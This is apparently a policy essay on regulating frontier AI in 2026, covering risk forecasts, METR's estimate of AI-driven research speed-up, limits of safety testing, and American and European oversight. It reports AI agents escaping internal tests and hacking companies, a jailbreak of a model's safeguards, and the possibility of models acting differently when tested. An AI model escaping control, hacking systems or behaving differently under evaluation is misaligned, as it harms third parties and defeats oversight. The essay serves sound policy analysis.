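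E-cigarettes, by contrast, came to face more rules. The FDA first tried to treat them as drug products, which would have required its approval, but a court decided in 2010 that most were tobacco products. The agency then needed a further rule to bring them under the tobacco law, and issued it in May 2016, two months after Wansley's article appeared. From then on, new e-cigarettes legally needed the FDA's permission, but millions of Americans already used them, and many products stayed on sale without authorisation.

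Frontier AI fits the compromise when a company builds it into something that already needs approval, such as a device for reading X-rays. The general-purpose model did not belong to any licensed category, so rules for it had to wait for a statute. The wait was short in Europe because the European Commission had already proposed an AI law in 2021. That proposal was organised largely around particular uses, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

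Those duties fall short of the screening that drugs face. Under the European law, for example, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents but don't need a licence to release a model. The scope of the reporting duty is also unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service for distributing software, and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason. The compromise explains why general-purpose models started without a regulator, but not why legislators then asked developers for reports when they had asked seed companies for proof of safety.

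## Whether the harm from advanced AI can be estimated

Legislators can ask AI developers for incident reports or for proof of safety, but they can match the demand to the risk only if someone can estimate the risk. The estimate also has to persuade people who disagree about AI, or those it contradicts will treat it as one more opinion. Researchers have surveyed experts, run forecasting contests, counted accidents, traced the steps that could lead to disaster and tested the models. Nobody has yet produced a probability of catastrophe that both sides accept, but some of this work answers narrower questions that a regulator can act on.

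### Experts and forecasters

Katja Grace led the best-known survey of AI researchers, which covered more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and that the averages were above 10 per cent.

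Oddly, the question with the narrower wording received the higher figure. The 5 per cent figure came from a question about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, by any route. The 10 per cent figure came from a question about people failing to control AI, which is only one of those routes and so should have received the lower figure. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the gap suggests that many gave rough impressions.

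Forecasting tournaments try to improve on such estimates by recruiting people with good records and having them explain their reasoning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate on shorter-range questions. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, about eight times as high, and the gap hardly narrowed after months of debate.

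Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but the dates for some shorter-term ones have passed. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust them less about how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about whether a more capable AI would kill people.

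Opinions still vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. The post also has a section on the many sceptics.

### Accidents and the routes to disaster

Insurers use claims records to price car insurance, and some records of AI incidents also exist. Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 reported incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists paid more attention. We can't turn the count into a rate without knowing how often people used these systems.

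We can learn even less from the absence of a catastrophe. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 53 per cent in each of those years, there would still have been a 1-in-20 chance of getting through all four without one. So the record rules out only very high yearly risks, and it is weak evidence about models that didn't exist for most of that time.

Another approach is to break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute did something like this for engineered disease, with 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was 0.3 per cent. They thought this would rise to 1.5 per cent if an AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, which implies at least 1,200 more expected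 deaths a year. Most of them didn't expect an AI to do this before 2030, but testing suggested that one already had. They thought that screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on models would reduce the risk to about 0.4 per cent.

These numbers are still opinions, but they are more useful to a regulator than a single figure for extinction. They link the risk to a testable capability and include estimates of how much two particular measures would reduce it.

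Loss of control is harder to break down. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, from the invention of powerful AI agents to a permanent catastrophe, and got about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers who used their own probabilities for the same steps got results from far below 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Small disagreements about each step grow when the estimates are multiplied. If each of six estimates is a third too low, the product is about one-eleventh of what it should be.

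### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, depend less on opinion. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the number of hours a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts.

In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March the longest measured horizon was around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. But the new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

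The interval was wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that the method needs a mixture of tasks the model can and can't do, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. This made it hard to tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become noisier. By November the difficulty had grown, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added "and are getting harder to measure" to the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One way to address this is to combine several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

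Even a precise test score would fall short of an estimate of harm. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Test tasks usually have clear instructions and easily checked answers, unlike much of what people do at work or what an AI would have to do to escape human control.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

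The most detailed outside measurement so far concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research, which matters because faster progress would leave developers and governments less time to notice a danger and respond. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

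Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind that conclusion.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
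| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Some specialists had expected much less acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

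AI may be speeding up researchers' work by more than the headline figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, since good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This is weak support for Cotra's estimate, because METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

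People outside Anthropic can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors.

The assessment also shows how hard it is to act on an uncertain measurement. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from figures in it that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show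 whether the true figure is above or below 2. In early November Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it had already met it.

Crossing the early warning threshold does not mean a catastrophe is likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. METR measured how fast the models were improving, so someone who thinks developers can control much more capable models could accept every figure in the table and still consider the risk small.

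### Whether AI can have a crash test

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) doubt that any set of tests could show that a model is safe. Engineers can rely on one crash test for many crashes because physics connects them. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because the forces are smaller. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that drug trials work in a similar way, because researchers can use biology to decide which patients to include.

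Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. A model learns whatever patterns in its training data improve its performance, and these may not be the ones its makers intended. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, every dangerous request contains the word "help". A toy that had learned to refuse any sentence with that word would get a perfect score, but it would still tell a child how to build a bomb if she asked without using the word. The researchers add that longer tests don't solve the problem, because developers keep adjusting their models until the models pass.

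Their conclusion is that people should approve every decision an AI makes in high-risk uses, and that products for low-risk uses should carry warnings.

The best reply is that regulators can learn a lot from testing a product even without a theory of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. If a regulator picks 3,000 of real users' requests at random and the toy handles all of them safely, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests. And understanding a product's physics doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Between 1990 and 2008, American airbags that had passed crash tests inflated with too much force and killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulation of cars and drugs is imperfect, but answer that when something goes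 wrong, engineers can correct the theory.

This reply works for common failures in ordinary use, if the developer hasn't seen the test, but much less well for catastrophes. The regulator would need about 300 million requests to show in the same way that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million. She also couldn't sample situations that haven't arisen yet, and a model might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

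Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that completes a cyberattack in a laboratory is capable of one, regardless of how it did so, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions. Governments can therefore treat evidence of a dangerous ability as a reason to increase oversight, but should be slower to relax oversight when a test finds no such ability.

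### Whether the probabilities exist at all

A deeper objection is that nobody could estimate the probability of an event like an AI catastrophe, however good the evidence. Philosophers and economists call this deep uncertainty. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) traces the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes. In 1937 Keynes wrote that there was "no scientific basis" for calculating some probabilities, such as that of a European war or of a given copper price in 20 years. More recently, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King have applied the idea to catastrophes, including pandemics and "our subjection to robots". They think putting probabilities on such events misleads people, and we can only tell stories about them.

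If they are right, nobody can calculate the expected harm from AI. Some people who accept this invoke the precautionary principle and want governments to guard against the worst outcome regardless of how likely it is.

Phillips-Robins replies that people can refuse to state a probability, but their choices still imply one. Someone who says nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway, and then takes the subway to work, is acting as if the chance is tiny. A government's choice to do nothing about a risk implies a probability in the same way.

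Such a choice implies an estimate of the risk, which we can work out. Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone in the United States. If we value each life at $10 million, a round figure somewhat below the official one for transport, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 34,000. A minister who accepts these figures but turns the programme down is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if she insists that nobody can know.

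Phillips-Robins also describes a more formal version of the argument, called a Dutch book. Suppose an official will sell two tickets, one for 20 cents that pays $1 if a disaster happens and one for 70 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who buys both pays 90 cents and always collects $1. The official loses because her prices add up to less than $1, whereas consistent probabilities would make them add up to exactly $1. Refusing to bet would avoid the loss, but a policymaker doesn't have that option.

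This argument shows that decisions imply probabilities, but not how to find good ones. The political theorist Jon Elster observed that you could make a political scientist state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. Phillips-Robins accepts that people judge probabilities badly and thinks they should try to do better. He points out that precaution relies on the same fallible judgement. He adds that it often doesn't settle what to do, because AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity, so either building it or banning it could lead to the worse outcome.

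Kay and King have good reason to distrust anyone who claims that the risk is 5 per cent rather than 3. But the minister only has to decide whether the risk is above or below 1 in 34,000, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on that.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A very small probability can still mean a large expected loss. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) showed this for the Brookhaven collider, which some people feared might turn the Earth into strange matter. The CERN team calculated that the chance of disaster over the experiment's ten years was below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive at the time, that allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's revised limit of 1 in 100,000 allowed up to 60,000.

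Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk could still be zero. It is a mistake to quote the 60,000 as the expected death toll, or to conclude from "less than 1 in 50 million" that the experiment is safe.

He also gives an example of a probability with no calculation behind it. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The surviving analysis contains no such figure. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and thought it far too high. Figures for AI can look equally precise, so their derivation is worth checking.

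Phillips-Robins adds two cautions about using these numbers. The first is that past averages can mislead when extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Statisticians call such distributions fat-tailed. Nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, but the worst pandemics kill far more people than all the others. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in American share prices was 50.3 per cent, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would have predicted a largest rise of about 16 per cent. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, the average harm from hundreds of minor incidents could look reassuringly low until one event caused more harm than all of them together.

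Fat tails also cause trouble for cost-benefit analysis. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some common assumptions, the expected cost of climate change is infinite, which would justify spending almost everything to prevent it. Analysts can avoid this by assuming a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, but the result then depends on the limit they choose.

Estimates that involve tiny chances of enormous losses also need caution. If extinction is counted as bad enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it can outweigh a programme that will almost certainly save thousands of people from air pollution. Anyone could then demand public money by inventing a big enough disaster. Phillips-Robins suggests becoming more sceptical as the claimed benefit grows, because a programme that supposedly saves billions of lives is more likely to rest on a mistake than one that saves ten.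 He would still start with a cost-benefit analysis, but when a tiny probability drives the result, he wants officials to be able to defend the policy in words as well as numbers.

That is a good rule for particle colliders. It gives less reason to dismiss the risk from AI, because most estimates from researchers and forecasters are between a fraction of 1 per cent and 10 per cent, and people insure their houses against smaller risks.

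### How much spending the estimates would justify

The table shows how much the disagreement matters for a programme that would remove a hundredth of the risk of AI killing everyone within the next ten years. It counts only American lives, at $10 million each. The low probability comes from spreading the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent evenly over the decades to 2100. The high one matches the larger median from the survey of researchers, although they weren't asked about a ten-year period.

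| Chance of extinction in ten years | Expected American deaths | Expected deaths the programme prevents | Most it is worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 170,000 | 1,700 | $17 billion |
| 1 per cent | 3.4 million | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 10 per cent | 34 million | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |

The justified spending in the table varies by a factor of 200. People whose views fall at opposite ends of that range would disagree about a $100 billion programme, but they should all support a $10 billion one.

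They might also disagree about how much risk to accept. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year. In standard economics, the answer is 33 per cent if an extra dollar loses its value fairly slowly as people get richer, and 2 per cent or less if it loses value faster. If AI would also halve death rates, even the more cautious people should accept about 25 per cent, since it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them.

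In his paper on spending, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks what share of GDP the United States should devote to making it safer. He was struck that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In his main case, he assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

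On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. It rises to 23.2 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent, and falls to 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the best level is zero, because even the first dollar spent costs more than it saves. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

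These totals look too high, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years would cost about $88,000 per person, even counting only the average American's consumption of $56,000 a year. It would cut each person's risk of dying from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The spending seems worthwhile in the model because the model includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. With all ten years counted, Jones's main case would justify no spending until the risk passed about 2.4 per cent.

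That correction matters less than it might seem, because the result depends heavily on how much risk the spending removes. Jones's main case is pessimistic about this, implying that the first $10 billion would remove only about one part in 8,000 of the risk. If it removed one part in 100, as in the table, the money would be worth spending even at the superforecasters' probability.

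## How much oversight advanced AI had by December 2026

The main American office for testing frontier AI had roughly $15 million to spend in 2026. On the figures in the last section, removing all of the ten-year risk that superforecasters estimated would be worth $1.7 trillion to Americans, so a budget of that size would pay for itself if it removed about one part in 110,000 of the risk.

Some rules apply to AI, and other products face little regulation. Dietary supplements, for example, go on sale without anyone's approval. Max Tegmark was therefore wrong when he told CNBC, according to MIT News, that AI was the only "completely unregulated" industry. His comparison of AI with sandwiches is more specific and so easier to check. In a later version, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an inspector who finds 18 rats in Tegmark's kitchen can stop him selling sandwiches, but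 has to admit that Tegmark may legally release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons, and superintelligent robots he can't control.

### Sandwiches, drugs, reactors and models

The table compares American rules for four activities. The budget and staff figures are recent and rounded, and the food row uses the Agriculture Department's meat inspectors because cities run their own restaurant inspections.

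| | New York sandwich shop | New drug | Nuclear reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before starting | City permit | FDA can block human trials and must approve sale | Federal licences to build and operate | None |
| Inspection | Unannounced, usually at least once a year | Factories and trial sites | Federal inspectors based at the plant | Only if the developer agrees |
| Mandatory reporting | Workers diagnosed with salmonella and some other infections, in most states | Serious unexpected side effects, within 15 days | Emergencies, within an hour | Safety plans, and some incidents within 15 days (California) |
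| Power to stop the activity | City can close the shop at once | FDA can withdraw approval | Regulator can order an immediate shutdown | No power designed for AI, but export controls can restrict access |
| Penalties | Up to $2,000 per violation | Seizure, fines and prison | Over $350,000 a day per violation | Up to $1 million per violation (California) |
| Regulator's resources | Meat inspection: $1.2 billion, over 8,000 staff | Whole FDA: $7 billion, about 18,000 staff before cuts in 2025 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission: just under $1 billion, about 2,800 staff | Center for AI Standards and Innovation: $15 million |

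Tegmark is right about permission, since the frontier model is the only one of the four that needs none. Even a food cart vendor in New York needs a licence, a food safety course and a Health Department inspection before selling anything (Times Union, *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence*, 2025). He is also right about inspection, because no American official can enter an AI company and demand to test a model.

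The comparison with sandwich shops fails on reporting. California requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe, and a sandwich shop doesn't have to publish a similar plan for mass poisoning.

AI penalties that look heavy are small relative to the companies' size. California's law reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine costs them less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. By comparison, a $2,000 fine costs a shop that takes in $500,000 a year 0.4 per cent.

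Budgets need the most care to compare because the agencies oversee very different numbers of sites or companies. The meat inspectors have 80 times as much money as the AI centre, but they cover nearly 7,000 plants, so they have less than $200,000 for each. If about ten companies develop frontier models, the AI centre has $1.5 million for each. Nuclear power still gets more than AI by this measure, since the commission spends about $10 million for each of the country's 94 working reactors, although some of that pays for other work.

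Sandwiches are an odd standard for strict oversight because inspection frequency depends on the type of sandwich. The Agriculture Department inspects a factory every day if it makes packaged, open-faced ham sandwiches. If the factory adds a second slice of bread, it comes under the FDA, which may not visit for five years. Milk is a better comparison because dairies test every tanker load for antibiotics and inspectors visit farms at least twice a year. Dent (2026), in *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*, adds that AI, unlike milk, can hack companies and governments.

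Tegmark exaggerates when his inspector calls everything legal. Knowingly helping a terrorist make a biological weapon is a federal crime, whether or not AI is involved. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes state attorneys general using consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI companies. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the companies are announcing plans to build "illegally dangerous products". She also argues that the special AI regulator and federal override of state laws they ask for would free them from laws that already apply.

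But nearly all of these laws apply only once a product is on sale, whereas the health inspector can act before a restaurant serves anyone.

### An office that can only ask

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Companies hand over their models to CAISI under voluntary agreements.

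FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Another $5 million, this year's half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, brings its total to $15 million. For comparison, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the same department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

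Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but that neither companies nor other officials are legally required to listen to them. The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

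In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its test results. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected that publication helps other researchers. He added that the centre had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Officials can still read the results in private, but if they ignore an alarming one, nobody outside the government will know.

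Congress has come closest to acting on the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in late June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law. The bill would provide $20 million a year, though FedScoop reports that Obernolte told a House hearing the job probably needs closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

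Obernolte's larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise the $100 million and make frontier developers hire licensed auditors. It would also override more state laws than most Democrats would accept, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. By early December, neither these bills nor the Sanders-Casar bill to pause advanced AI had become law.

### The executive order of June 2

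The administration came into office opposed to rules on AI, but changed course in spring 2026 after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Goldman reports that in May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future models should be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

The order that followed was much weaker. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises a mandatory licence or any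 other advance clearance.

Industry influenced at least part of the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a draft that the White House rejected in May. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

Officials finished the details of the framework in August but didn't publish them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for which models it covers is also classified. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered. Hiding the test questions makes sense, because developers could train a model to pass them and attackers might learn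 from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret threshold is set at the right level, or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. The order also concentrates on cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not meet its threshold.

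### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory clearance, the administration forced two models off the market.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On June 12, the company received a government directive to cut off access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

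The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of the older and weaker models the company tested could identify the same flaws. For one flaw, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit it, and every model tested could do that too. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

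Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government never published its side. But if the company's tests were right, the order removed very little risk, because anyone who wanted to find those flaws could have used another model.

The government has not published the order's legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the probable basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department regularly uses such letters to stop particular sales of computer chips to China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

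This choice of law fits the view that agency mandates shape oversight. The government was worried about a trick that any user could try, but the power it had was over exports, so the order applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American hacker could have kept using Fable.

CAISI had tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out.

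Two weeks later, White House officials asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The government approved the first customers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI complied, but said this was not how it preferred to release models.

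OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, after more testing by CAISI. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) first described this as a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but in practice OpenAI had just spent two weeks selling its best model only to customers the government had approved, shortly after a rival lost its newest products overnight.

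The US government has somewhat more power to stop an AI product than Tegmark suggests. Three days after launch, it stopped a model that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. But unlike restaurants, AI companies have no standard they can read in advance and no procedure for contesting such a decision on its merits. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a clear and fair process.

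### The White House Accord

In July several AI models escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked several companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tegmark, the agent spent four and a half days trying to complete its task before it found this way to do it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests. Meta reported a similar incident in August.

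More than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies then asked the government to support international efforts to slow AI development if necessary. President Trump said he was looking at controls but didn't want to restrict the developers, because the country had to stay ahead of China.

On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

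*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what the six companies promised. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members receive the results. The promise to monitor for attempts to enter other systems is plainly a response to the summer's escapes. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

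The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They must also announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on the board is weaker. Companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

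A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if it then gave the auditor little to examine. Still, the promise has dates, so it is easier to check than most voluntary pledges, and by February it should be clear which companies have kept it.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes the most direct American duties on frontier developers. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers.

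It doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. The definition of an incident is also open to interpretation. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so an agent that hacks several companies without hurting anyone might not qualify.

New York has passed a similar law, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027. Most other state laws cover particular uses of AI. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) finds that legislators across the country have introduced many AI bills but enacted few, mostly narrow ones. The city's own law on software that screens job applicants is an example of a narrow law.

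Even these laws face federal opposition. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, and a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode California's law without replacing it, the reporting and penalty cells in the table's last column would be nearly empty.

### Europe, Britain and China

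The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier models of any Western government. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of these models since August 2025, and on August 2, 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models and order it to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

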